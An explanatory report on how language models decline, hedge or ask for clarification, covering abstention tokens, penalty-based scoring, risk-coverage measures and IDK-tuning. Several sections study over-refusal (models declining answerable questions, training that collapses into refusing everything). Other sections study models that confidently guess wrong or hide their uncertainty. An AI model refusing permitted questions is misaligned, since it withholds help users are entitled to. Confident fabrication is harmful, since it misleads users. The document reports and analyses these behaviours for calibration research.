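# Explicit Abstention and Rephrase Actions in Language Models

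## Abstaining, asking for a rephrase and hedging

A language model generates text by prediction, and it will reply to almost any question, including ones it has no good answer to, unless its training or surrounding software prevents it. Developers have therefore looked for ways to let a model decline, either in ordinary cautious prose or through an abstention action, a distinct output that software can recognise without interpreting prose. The model can also send the question back to the user. A rephrase request asks for new wording without saying what was unclear, while a clarifying question asks for one specific missing detail. All of these involve a trade-off, because using them more often prevents some wrong answers but also withholds some correct ones.

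Take the question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?", which Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use as their running example. It leaves out which film the user means. Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in 1967 and Scarlett Johansson did in 2016. A model could reply in at least five ways:

| Output | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer | "Bill Murray." |
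| Hedged answer | "I'm not certain, but I think it was Scarlett Johansson." |
| Abstention | "I don't know." |
| Rephrase request | "Could you word the question differently?" |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean the 1967 film or the 2016 film?" |

Bill Murray voiced the bear. The hedged answer is right for one of the films, but the hedge is of little use because the user can't tell what is uncertain. The rephrase request has a similar weakness, because a user who responds with "Who played the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" still hasn't specified the film. The clarifying question takes an extra turn but gets the user the right answer, provided the model knows it for the film they pick.

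The right-hand column doesn't show whether an explicit action produced the words. "I don't know" might be ordinary text the model wrote, or it might be what an application displays when the model emits a specific symbol.

### Tokens, decoding and training

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For a token t and the text so far x:

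p(t | x) = exp(z_t) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Decoding is the procedure that picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Decoding happens outside the network, so a developer can alter it without changing the model. Adding a constant b to one token's score multiplies that token's odds by exp(b). With b = 2, a token's probability rises from 10% to about 45%.

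Some vocabulary entries are special tokens, which mark things like the end of a reply rather than standing for words. The surrounding software usually reads them and hides them from the user. A developer can add new special tokens, but they have no use until the model is trained on them.

Most of a model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as unanswerable questions paired with "I don't know". In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a reward function scores them. Training makes high-scoring replies more probable, so the size of the reward for abstaining compared with the rewards for right and wrong answers affects how often the model abstains.

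### Forms of explicit action

The most direct form of abstention is a new vocabulary token that means "I don't know". The developer trains the model to put probability on this token when its answer would probably be wrong, and the model then outputs the token instead of the answer.

A model can also put a tag before its response and still write the response in prose. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) added a new token to the front of every fine-tuning response, a "refuse" tag if the response declined and a "respond" tag if it didn't. The resulting model writes a tag first and then text to match. In one example, the model is asked when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". It writes a correction after the refuse tag, saying that H. G. Wells wrote the book and published it in 1897, but after the respond tag it claims that Orwell wrote it in 1952. The tag makes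 matching text likely but doesn't guarantee it, so Jain and colleagues still used another language model to read the responses and measure how often their model refused.

A model can abstain by writing a fixed string, which requires no change to its vocabulary. *Abstain-R1* (2026) prompts the model to put its final answer in a marked box. If the question is unanswerable, the model should write "I don't know." in the box, then ask for the missing information or explain why it can't answer. A program can detect the abstention just by comparing the contents of the box with the string.

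In a structured choice, the model selects from a short list of actions. Tang and colleagues prompt for a JSON object (text organized into named fields) whose action field contains ANSWER, CLARIFY or ABSTAIN. *PassiveQA* (2026) uses nearly the same list, but a separate planner picks the action before any text is generated. Developers can enforce the list with the feature described in OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide, which restricts the output to a schema so that no other action can appear.

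*When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a company assistant a longer menu of seven actions, including answering, asking for a missing fact, escalating to a human and refusing. Han and colleagues tested one 27-billion-parameter Korean model in two ways. In one, it reasoned at length and then wrote a JSON object; in the other, it picked one of seven permitted tokens without reasoning. On 2,800 items from policies like those in its training, the two methods were about equally accurate (93.5% and 94.1%), but the typical response time was 8.9 seconds for the first and 85 milliseconds for the second. On 300 items with unfamiliar policies, the first method scored 85.3% and the second 70.7%. Han and colleagues then separated the effects of reasoning and format. With reasoning switched off, they estimated the difference between the formats at zero,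 give or take about four points, while reasoning before the single token added 17 points. The lower accuracy therefore came from skipping the reasoning, and there is little sign that the single-token format itself was worse.

The last form is a stop signal from the decoder. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) monitor a model's written reasoning for 102 expressions such as "impossible to determine". Every 250 tokens, their program checks whether these expressions are appearing more often than they do when the model works on well-posed problems, and halts the model if they are. The operator decides what the system does next, such as returning "I don't know", asking the user for clarification, or summarising the reasoning so far. The model itself does not choose to abstain. Xie and colleagues designed the method partly because reasoning models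 often express uncertainty while reasoning and then answer anyway.

### What an explicit action gains and loses

Hedged prose is harder to count than an explicit action, partly because researchers disagree about which sentences count as declining. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query but treats it as a spectrum, on which "I can't answer the question, but I suppose..." is a partial abstention. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of models that watch videos, requires its language-model judge to record "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer. Jain and colleagues used a rubric that leans toward counting hedged answers as refusals. When they checked 150 of their judge's verdicts by hand, they found 13 errors, 12 of which were qualified answers that the judge had marked as responses when the rubric called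 for a refusal. The same hedged reply can therefore raise the abstention rate in one paper and lower it in another.

Simpler detectors can also misclassify replies. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (2024) searches for seven phrases, such as "unable to answer" and "don't know". A reply like "You haven't said which film you mean" contains none of them and would count as an attempted answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) instead uses 17 opening tokens that signal abstention. Two human annotators checked the list, and the disagreements (2.4%) came mostly from replies that start to answer and then reverse.

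A developer can also set a threshold for an explicit action. Jain and colleagues emit the refuse tag only if p(refuse | x) > T, where the developer or user chooses T. In the Orwell example, the same model produces the correction at a low T and the false date at a high T. A developer can't set a threshold for a hedge in prose the same way, because nobody knows what probability "I'm fairly sure" stands for in a given model's output.

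Explicit actions also allow routing, which may matter most in practice. Software can detect the action and pass the question to a person, a search tool or a stronger model. Commercial interfaces already support this for refusals of harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a safety classifier interrupts a Claude model, the response carries the stop reason "refusal", and the application can retry the request on another model. When the Claude model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, so a program that checks only the stop reason will miss it. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a separate refusal value with a similar purpose. The same mechanism would work when a model abstains because it doesn't know the answer.

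Explicit actions also let a developer impose hard rules. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) describes an assistant that must ask the user for details after a failed attempt instead of retrying blindly. A separate decision step can enforce this rule with a single check in the code, whereas a model that is only prompted to follow it could still retry.

Limiting the model to ANSWER or ABSTAIN loses nuance, because a partial answer fits neither. "Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film; I don't know about the older one" would satisfy many people who ask about the snake. Extra fields recover some of that nuance. The JSON format in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) pairs the decision to answer or abstain with a confidence from 0 to 100, and the follow-up question in *Abstain-R1* shows the user what was missing.

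It is less clear how much nuance hedged prose conveys. People do react to hedges, since Wen and colleagues cite one study in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." made users less confident in the system and less willing to accept its answers. But a hedge is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers, and they also cite work from 2024 that found models reluctant to express uncertainty even when their answers were wrong.

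### Reasons for declining

Wen and colleagues sort the reasons for abstaining by whether the problem lies in the query, the model's knowledge, or a conflict with human values. Problems with the query come in two kinds that call for different actions, so it helps to count them separately, which gives four reasons. The examples below come from Wen and colleagues' survey and from *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026).

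| Reason | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact | "What is Christoph Schlingensief's occupation?", put to a model that has seen little about him | A search, or a model that knows more |
| Unanswerable question | "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" | Nothing available today |
| Ambiguous question | "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" | One detail from the user |
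| Harmful request | A tutorial on picking the lock of a front door | Nothing; the model may well know how |

The distinction matters because of the difference shown in the right-hand column, and *PassiveQA* bases its rule on that difference. The model asks if the user could plausibly supply what is missing, and abstains if not. Questions with a false premise, like the one about Orwell, count as unanswerable, although correcting the premise serves the user better than a bare "I don't know".

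The categories depend partly on the model. Tang and colleagues point out that a model that has information about only the 2016 *Jungle Book* can give only one answer, however ambiguous the question is. If it asked which film the user meant and the user said the 1967 one, it could not answer.

Harmful requests differ from the other cases because the reason for declining is unrelated to doubt. However, Jain and colleagues train refusal tags for unsafe requests in the same way as for incomplete or indeterminate questions, and Itai and colleagues found some overlap inside the network. They wrote pairs of questions that differ in one phrase, such as *Casino Royale* with and without its year, or a real novel and an invented one. For each reason for declining, they averaged the model's internal activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) on each side of 64 pairs and treated the difference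 as a direction. Subtracting a direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made it decline less often.

Subtracting the direction for *harmful* requests also affected abstention. When Itai and colleagues did this and asked who played a non-existent film character, the model, which had earlier expressed uncertainty, named an invented actress. The directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.09 to 0.19 in the layers where steering worked best, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Still, the overlap was enough for Itai and colleagues to warn that reducing excessive abstention might also weaken safety behaviour. They tested only two small models, so it's unclear how far this applies to larger ones.

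What follows concerns the first three reasons, and takes in safety refusals only where one mechanism serves both.

### Over-refusal and the opposite error

Over-refusal means declining a question that the model could and should have answered. The opposite error is answering when the model should have declined. Wen and colleagues lay out the possibilities as five counts:

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Declined |
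|---|---|---|---|
| Question has an answer | N1 | N2 | N3 |
| Model should decline | – | N4 | N5 |

The usual over-refusal rate is N3 / (N1 + N2 + N3), the share of answerable questions that the model declines. Itai and colleagues measure the opposite error, missed abstentions, from the bottom row alone, as N4 / (N4 + N5). Wen and colleagues also count N2 as a miss, reasoning that a model about to give a wrong answer should abstain even if the question is answerable.

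That seems correct, but it complicates the over-refusal rate. N3 includes both questions the model would have answered correctly, which are true over-refusals, and questions it would have answered incorrectly, which it was right to decline. Separating the two requires finding out what the model would have answered.

Eliminating only one kind of error is easy, since a model can avoid over-refusals by never declining or avoid wrong answers by always declining. Xie and colleagues therefore set a maximum rate of false stops on well-posed questions, such as 5%, and then try to catch as many ill-posed questions as they can within that limit. Training gives less control over the balance between the two errors. Jain and colleagues mention that Llama-2-chat, an earlier chat model from Meta, refused too many queries, most likely because its fine-tuning data contained too many refusals. Wen and colleagues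 report several studies in which fine-tuning a model to abstain made it decline questions it should have answered.

The right balance between wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The standard tools for finding it are coverage (the share of questions the model answers), risk (the share of those answers that are wrong) and Chow's threshold (the probability of being right above which answering has a higher expected value than abstaining).

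## Payoffs, confidence thresholds and how abstention is measured

To decide when a model should decline, a developer first has to choose how heavily to penalize a wrong answer. The usual scoring rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is zero or greater. A developer might set λ close to 0 for a trivia app, where a mistake does the user very little harm. A λ of 9 would suit a setting in which one wrong answer cancels the benefit of nine right ones.

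### Chow's threshold

Suppose the model's best answer to a question has probability q of being right. If the model answers, it gains 1 point with probability q and loses λ points with probability 1 − q, so its expected score is

q × 1 − (1 − q) × λ = (1 + λ)q − λ

Abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore the better choice when (1 + λ)q − λ is above zero, which rearranges to

q > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is Chow's threshold. It is 0 when wrong answers carry no penalty, 0.5 at λ = 1, 0.75 at λ = 3 and 0.9 at λ = 9. A developer who wants answers only above a confidence of t should set λ to t / (1 − t).

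The threshold comes from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow derived the best rule for when a pattern recognition system, which sorts inputs such as printed characters into classes, should reject an input instead of classifying it. The general approach of choosing the policy with the lowest expected loss also comes from this paper, according to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give the threshold for language models, with the payoffs above.

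The derivation assumes that q is known, but a developer has only an estimate of it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Language models have the same problem, but per-class thresholds are hard to apply to them because their answers don't fall into a short list of classes.

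### A worked example

In this example, a model is asked 100 questions. It has a 0.9 chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 0.7 on another 30 and 0.3 on the last 30, so the expected numbers of correct answers are 36, 21 and 9. The table compares the expected scores of three policies at three penalties.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
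| Answer all 100 | 66 | 34 | 100% | 34% | **66** | 32 | −36 |
| Answer the first 70 | 57 | 13 | 70% | 18.6% | 57 | **44** | 18 |
| Answer the first 40 | 36 | 4 | 40% | 10% | 36 | 32 | **24** |

The best policy changes with the penalty λ. At λ = 1, the model should decline the 30 hardest questions. At λ = 3, the threshold rises to 0.75, and answering a question with a 0.7 chance of being correct loses 0.2 points on average instead of gaining 0.4. Above λ = 9, the model should decline all 100 questions.

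Errors in the confidence estimates can lower the score substantially. Suppose the model estimates its chance of being right on each of the hardest 30 questions at 0.8 when it is really 0.3. At λ = 3 it would answer them, lose 1.8 points on each on average, and end up with −30 instead of 24.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, which amounts to λ = 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps explain why models keep producing plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations. They prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading. An abstention scores 0. Some response is right, and there are finitely many plausible responses, so at least one of them has a nonzero chance of being right. However small that chance is, the response's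 expected score is above 0 and so beats abstaining.

For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, which is still higher than the zero chance from not answering. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model will get some facts wrong even if every training document is correct, because it can't infer facts that follow no pattern. In their simplified setting, if a fifth of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, the model should get at least about a fifth of all birthday facts wrong. A search tool fills some of these gaps, but when a search doesn't settle a question, the grading still favours guessing over abstaining.

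They also checked how ten influential benchmarks score "I don't know", and nine give it no credit. The exception is WildBench, in which another language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, an abstention might get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors could get a 5 or 6.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends this argument about incentives from benchmarks to reward models, the networks that score a model's replies during training. If the reward favours long, confident replies over accurate ones, training will push the model towards detailed fabrications.

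*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, provides the clearest evidence. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers counted and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini therefore had lower accuracy on the ordinary test because it declined more questions, not because it could answer fewer correctly.

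This shows that accuracy penalises a cautious model, but not how far the penalty has shaped the models that companies build. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that developers effectively optimise for headline scores when they choose data, methods and models, but they did not measure this. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though GPT-5-mini had lower accuracy on this test, so the incentive can't be decisive in every case.

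### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalties for wrong answers are much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues list several exams that use or have used them, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) had already applied them to AI models that answer questions about images. It used penalties of 1, 10 and 100, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 0.5, 0.91 and 0.99.

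Kalai and colleagues want each question to include an instruction to answer only above a confidence of t, along with the points for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". They suggest t = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a wrong answer at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version.) They would add these instructions to established benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence next to many popular tests that reward guessing.

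The worked example shows why disclosing the penalty, λ, helps. A model that isn't told λ has to use one policy throughout, and each of the three policies in the table is best at only one of the three penalties. A model that is told λ can switch between them and score 66, 44 and 24. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration, and a tester can check for it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at different stated thresholds.

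The 2026 version rewords the instruction as a reward for abstaining, on the grounds that people find it simpler. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. Answering then has an expected score of q, so it scores better than abstaining, on average, when q is above t. With t = 0.75, the three policies in the example score 66, 79.5 and 81, the same order as their scores of −36, 18 and 24 at λ = 3. Subtracting 75 from each of the new scores and dividing by 0.25 gives the λ = 3 scores.

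Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. They added a simple safeguard in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. On the ordinary test, this reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini, so a developer who cares about accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised all four scores, with Gemini's rising from 0.46 to 0.55.

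Much of that reversal comes from the penalty itself, not from disclosing it. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, the safeguard still raised every score (Gemini's went from 0.43 to 0.52). Stating the penalty in the question had a separate effect. Without the safeguard, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, so the models did adjust to the stakes, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by declining every question.

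Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helps when the stated penalty is zero, but this supports their case less strongly. Abstaining makes no sense without a penalty, so they used a different procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The small gains, such as from 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini, come from having a second attempt.

### Replies to the proposal

Some commentators, including The Algorithmic Bridge in *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, doubted that the argument was new. Kalai and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that others had already noticed that right-or-wrong grading fails to measure hallucination. Their contribution is mainly the disclosed penalty and the plan to add it to popular benchmarks. Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* describes that plan as the hard part because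 it requires coordination across the industry. A company that switched alone would publish scores that nobody could compare with its competitors'.

Another difficulty is that real users rarely state a penalty. When someone asks about a drug dose, the model has to infer that the stakes are high. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a test with undisclosed but well-chosen penalties could measure whether a model judges the stakes correctly. But someone would have to decide how bad each mistake is. Stating a penalty avoids that judgment, but the score then measures only how well a model follows a given threshold.

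Even a model that follows Chow's rule perfectly makes mistakes, because it answers whenever the odds are good enough. In the worked example, the best policy at λ = 3 gives four wrong answers. The summary of a talk by co-author Vempala (2025), *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, therefore overstates what a penalty can do when it presents this kind of scoring as a way to eliminate hallucinations.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, take a different approach, in which the model always answers and also states a confidence c between 0 and 1. Their training reward combines the right-or-wrong score with a Brier score, which is the squared gap between c and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong). The expected gap is

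q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²

Its slope with respect to c is 2(c − q), so the gap is smallest at c = q and the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Nobody has to choose λ during training. An application can instead compare c with its own threshold and hide answers that fall below it.

A good confidence score is not enough. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, report 0% confidence each time and have no calibration error. Damani and colleagues guard against this by also rewarding correct answers, but users still see the wrong answers unless the application hides them.

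Che and colleagues give the most serious reply. They agree that the penalty rule is right for a rational agent, but show that a model trained on it step by step can gradually come to refuse every question, including those it can answer. A rule that works well for grading may therefore be a poor training reward.

### Coverage, risk and the curve between them

A penalty score reduces a model's behaviour to one number that depends on the chosen λ. Coverage and risk are two separate measures that can be calculated without choosing λ. Coverage is the fraction of questions the model answers, and risk is the fraction of those answers that are wrong.

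Risk is the share of answered questions that the model gets wrong, while the hallucination rate is usually the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions. A model that answers 80 questions out of 100 and gets 8 of them wrong has a risk of 10% and a hallucination rate of 8%.

If a system gives each answer a confidence score, the developer can choose its coverage by setting a threshold. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) do this in *Knowing When Not to Answer* for a system that checks scientific claims. The system breaks a claim into conditions, compares each with the evidence and returns its verdict only if its confidence is at least τ. At τ = 0 it answers everything, and as τ rises to 1 it comes to answer little or nothing. Plotting risk against coverage as τ changes gives the risk–coverage curve. Abdaljalil and colleagues found that the models they tested differed only modestly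 in plain accuracy, while withholding low-confidence verdicts reduced risk substantially.

The area under this curve (AURC) summarises it in one number:

AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc

where r(c) is the risk at coverage c. Lower is better. In the worked example, answering the questions in order of confidence gives an area of about 0.17. If the confidence scores were random, the risk would be 34% at every level of coverage and the area would be 0.34. If they separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, the area would be about 0.07. It would not reach zero, because the model would still get 34 of the 100 questions wrong if it answered them all. The area therefore depends both on how many questions the model can answer and on how well its confidence sorts them.

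The area also gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels nobody would use. When an application has a fixed tolerance for error, the coverage at that risk is more informative. Whitehead and colleagues found that image-question models with over 70% accuracy could answer fewer than 7.5% of questions at 1% risk when they relied on their own output probabilities. For one model, a separate network trained to predict whether an answer was right raised coverage at that risk from 6.8% to 15.6%.

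A limit on risk can lead to different decisions from a penalty, because risk is an average over all the questions answered. In the worked example, the first 70 questions have a risk of 18.6%. With a limit of 25%, the developer could add ten of the hardest questions, bringing the total to 20 wrong answers out of 80. The model is more likely to get each of those ten wrong than right, and at λ = 1 each would lose 0.4 points on average, but the easier questions keep the overall risk within the limit. Chow's threshold would exclude the ten because it judges each question separately.

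### What common scores assume an abstention is worth

Many papers on abstention report a single score instead of coverage and risk. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that any such score over all questions must give abstentions a value relative to right and wrong answers, even if nobody states it. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of an abstention is also the confidence above which answering improves the score. The table adds the results for the three policies in the worked example.

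| Score | Value of an abstention | All 100 | First 70 | First 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0, the same as a wrong answer | **66%** | 57% | 36% |
| Accuracy minus hallucination rate | 0.5, halfway between | 32 | **44** | 32 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 1, the same as a right answer | 34% | 13% | **4%** |

Each score favors a different policy for when to answer, even with the same model and questions. Accuracy is equivalent to the λ = 0 rule, and accuracy minus hallucination rate is equivalent to the λ = 1 rule. Hallucination rate alone favors answering only when the model is certain.

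Some papers report accuracy on the answered questions alone, which equals 1 minus the risk and is 66%, 81% and 90% for the three policies. This measure gives abstentions no value, but it also ignores how many there were, so a model that answers one easy question and declines the other 99 can score 100%.

### Comparing methods at equal coverage

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and the other answers 80% and gets 90% right.

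| | Answers 5% | Answers 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.95% | 72% |
| Hallucination rate | 0.05% | 8% |
| Risk | 1% | 10% |

The cautious model has a lower hallucination rate but also lower accuracy. Under the penalty rule, it scores higher only if λ is above about 8.4. None of these figures shows which model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If the other model answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, it might also get 99% of them right.

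A model can lower its hallucination rate without any skill at abstaining. If the model in the worked example declined half of its questions at random, it would give 17 wrong answers instead of 34, which would halve its hallucination rate but leave its risk at 34%.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods at the same coverage. A model trained to abstain usually has one fixed coverage, so it appears on the graph as a single point. A system that withholds low-confidence answers appears as a curve, and the researchers adjust its threshold until it answers the same share of questions as the trained model. They then compare the two risks, and can examine whether any difference comes from better answers or from better choices about which to withhold.

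Matching coverage also removes the need to agree on a penalty. At coverage c and risk r, the average score per question under the penalty rule is

c × (1 − (1 + λ)r)

If two methods have the same c, the one with the lower r scores higher at every λ. Accuracy and the hallucination rate give the same ranking, because both methods answer the same number of questions, so the one with fewer wrong answers has more right ones. This ranking holds only at that coverage. A method that scores higher at 70% coverage could score lower at 30%, and a model with one fixed coverage can't be tested at another without retraining it or adding a threshold.

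## An "I don't know" token learned in continued pretraining

In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) teach an existing model to use an abstention token, [IDK], by continuing its pretraining on ordinary text. They call this method IDK-tuning. The new token starts with a random embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network). The training text needs no questions, answers or labels, because it already supplies the correct next token at every position. When the model's top prediction differs from that token, training pushes some probability towards [IDK].

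### Moving part of the target to [IDK]

In ordinary pretraining, the target puts all its weight on the correct next token, and the loss is −log p(correct). IDK-tuning moves a share u of that weight to [IDK]:

loss = −(1 − u) log p(correct) − u log p([IDK])

u = Π × (1 − p(correct) / p(top))

Here p(top) is the highest probability the model gives to any token, and Π is an upper limit on u. Cohen and colleagues set Π to 0.5. They write λ for u, but λ stands for the wrong-answer penalty in this report.

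Suppose the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.2 (treating each as one token). Then u = 0.5 × (1 − 0.2/0.5) = 0.3, so the target is 0.7 on "Canberra" and 0.3 on [IDK]. The model still learns the fact, but it also learns to put some probability on [IDK] where its top prediction is wrong. If "Canberra" already had the highest probability, u would be 0.

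Cohen and colleagues call u the Uncertainty Factor, which is a little misleading because u is closer to a measure of error than of uncertainty. It measures how far the probability of the correct token falls below that of the model's top prediction. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 and the correct answer, "Canberra", 0.01, it is confident, yet u is 0.49, close to its maximum. But u is 0 when a model gives ten words, including the correct one, equal probability, even though the model is then very uncertain.

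[IDK] can become the top prediction even though the correct token always keeps at least half of the target, because the correct token varies across passages while [IDK] stays the same. Suppose ten passages look alike to the model but continue with ten different words, and u is 0.3 each time. On average, the targets give each word 7% and [IDK] 30%, which makes [IDK] the top prediction.

### Why training can collapse into [IDK]

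The same property makes [IDK] an easy way to reduce the loss. Cohen and colleagues found that simply replacing the ordinary loss with the new one makes the model put most of its probability on [IDK] everywhere.

If Π is 1, nothing limits u, and a model can get a lower loss by abstaining everywhere than by predicting the text fairly well. Suppose the model gives [IDK] a probability of 0.99 and the correct token 0.001. Since [IDK] is the top token, u is about 0.999 and the loss is about 0.02 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and ranks it first has a loss of 0.69. With Π at 0.5, the loss for abstaining everywhere rises to about 3.5, because half of the target stays on the correct token.

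The second safeguard is an extra term that applies only when the correct token is on top:

extra loss = −log(1 − p([IDK]))

It adds 0.01 when p([IDK]) is 0.01 and 0.36 when p([IDK]) is 0.3, which discourages the model from abstaining when it already knows the answer.

Cohen and colleagues also tested how these parts affect the balance between the two kinds of error, by measuring how often the tuned model predicts [IDK] on questions the original model got wrong and on those it got right. The second rate approximates over-refusal, although some of the original model's right answers may have been lucky guesses. Raising Π increased both rates. Calculating u from the formula instead of fixing it at Π lowered the second rate with little effect on the first, as did the extra term.

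### Results on Mistral-7B

Cohen and colleagues ran their main experiment on Mistral-7B-v0.1, an open 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. They trained it on about 1 billion tokens from The Pile, a public text collection, and tested it on five sets of factual questions. Three come from LAMA, a test of simple facts, and the others are TriviaQA and PopQA. The model had no chat training, so they used GPT-4 to turn the TriviaQA and PopQA questions into sentences to complete. For example, "Where was Michael Jackson born?" would become "Michael Jackson was born in".

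Their results use precision, the share of answered questions that the model gets right (1 minus the risk), and recall, the share of all questions that it gets right. Coverage is recall divided by precision. The original model answers every question, so its precision and recall are equal. Semantic entropy, the strongest baseline, samples several completions, groups them by meaning and answers only if more than half fall into one group.

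| Test set | Original | [IDK] precision | [IDK] recall | [IDK] coverage | Semantic entropy precision | Semantic entropy recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1% | 71.1% | 40.6% | 57% | 70.1% | 38.9% |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2% | 88.5% | 65.5% | 74% | 88.0% | 65.4% |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8% | 72.0% | 44.3% | 62% | 70.2% | 44.5% |
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 72.5% | 52.0% | 72% | 68.5% | 52.5% |
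| PopQA | 35.5% | 78.1% | 20.5% | 26% | 68.7% | 20.4% |

The trade-off varies a lot between test sets. On TriviaQA, the tuned model declines 28% of the questions and gets as many right as before. On PopQA, it declines about 74 of every 100 questions, which removes about 59 wrong answers and 15 right ones. Under the penalty rule, this is worthwhile if λ is above about 0.26.

The extra training text doesn't explain the gains. When Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral on the same text with the ordinary loss, its average accuracy barely changed, and its accuracy on PopQA was 35.2%.

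They also compared two cheaper baselines. One answers only if the first token's probability is above a threshold, which they tuned on separate data. The other, P(True), asks the model whether its own answer is true. Averaging over the five sets gives:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| P(True) | 56.4% | 45.4% |
| Probability threshold | 68.0% | 39.7% |
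| Semantic entropy | 73.1% | 44.3% |
| IDK-tuning | 76.4% | 44.6% |

Most of the improvement over the original model is therefore available without a new token. IDK-tuning gets about as many questions right as semantic entropy, and its precision is higher by 0.5 to 1.8 points on the LAMA sets, 4.0 on TriviaQA and 9.4 on PopQA. Cohen and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per setting and report no error bars, so the LAMA differences may be noise. The PopQA difference is harder to dismiss, since it amounts to about 6 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 9. Still, the semantic entropy baseline used a fixed majority rule, and a stricter rule might have narrowed the gap.

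Semantic entropy needs several completions for every question, while IDK-tuning needs one round of further pretraining, after which the model can signal an abstention in a single pass.

On a group of mostly multiple-choice tests, IDK-tuning raised average precision from 28.2% to 48.8% and lowered recall to 20.8%. The probability threshold reached 45.0% precision and 18.5% recall, so the token's advantage was also modest on these tests.

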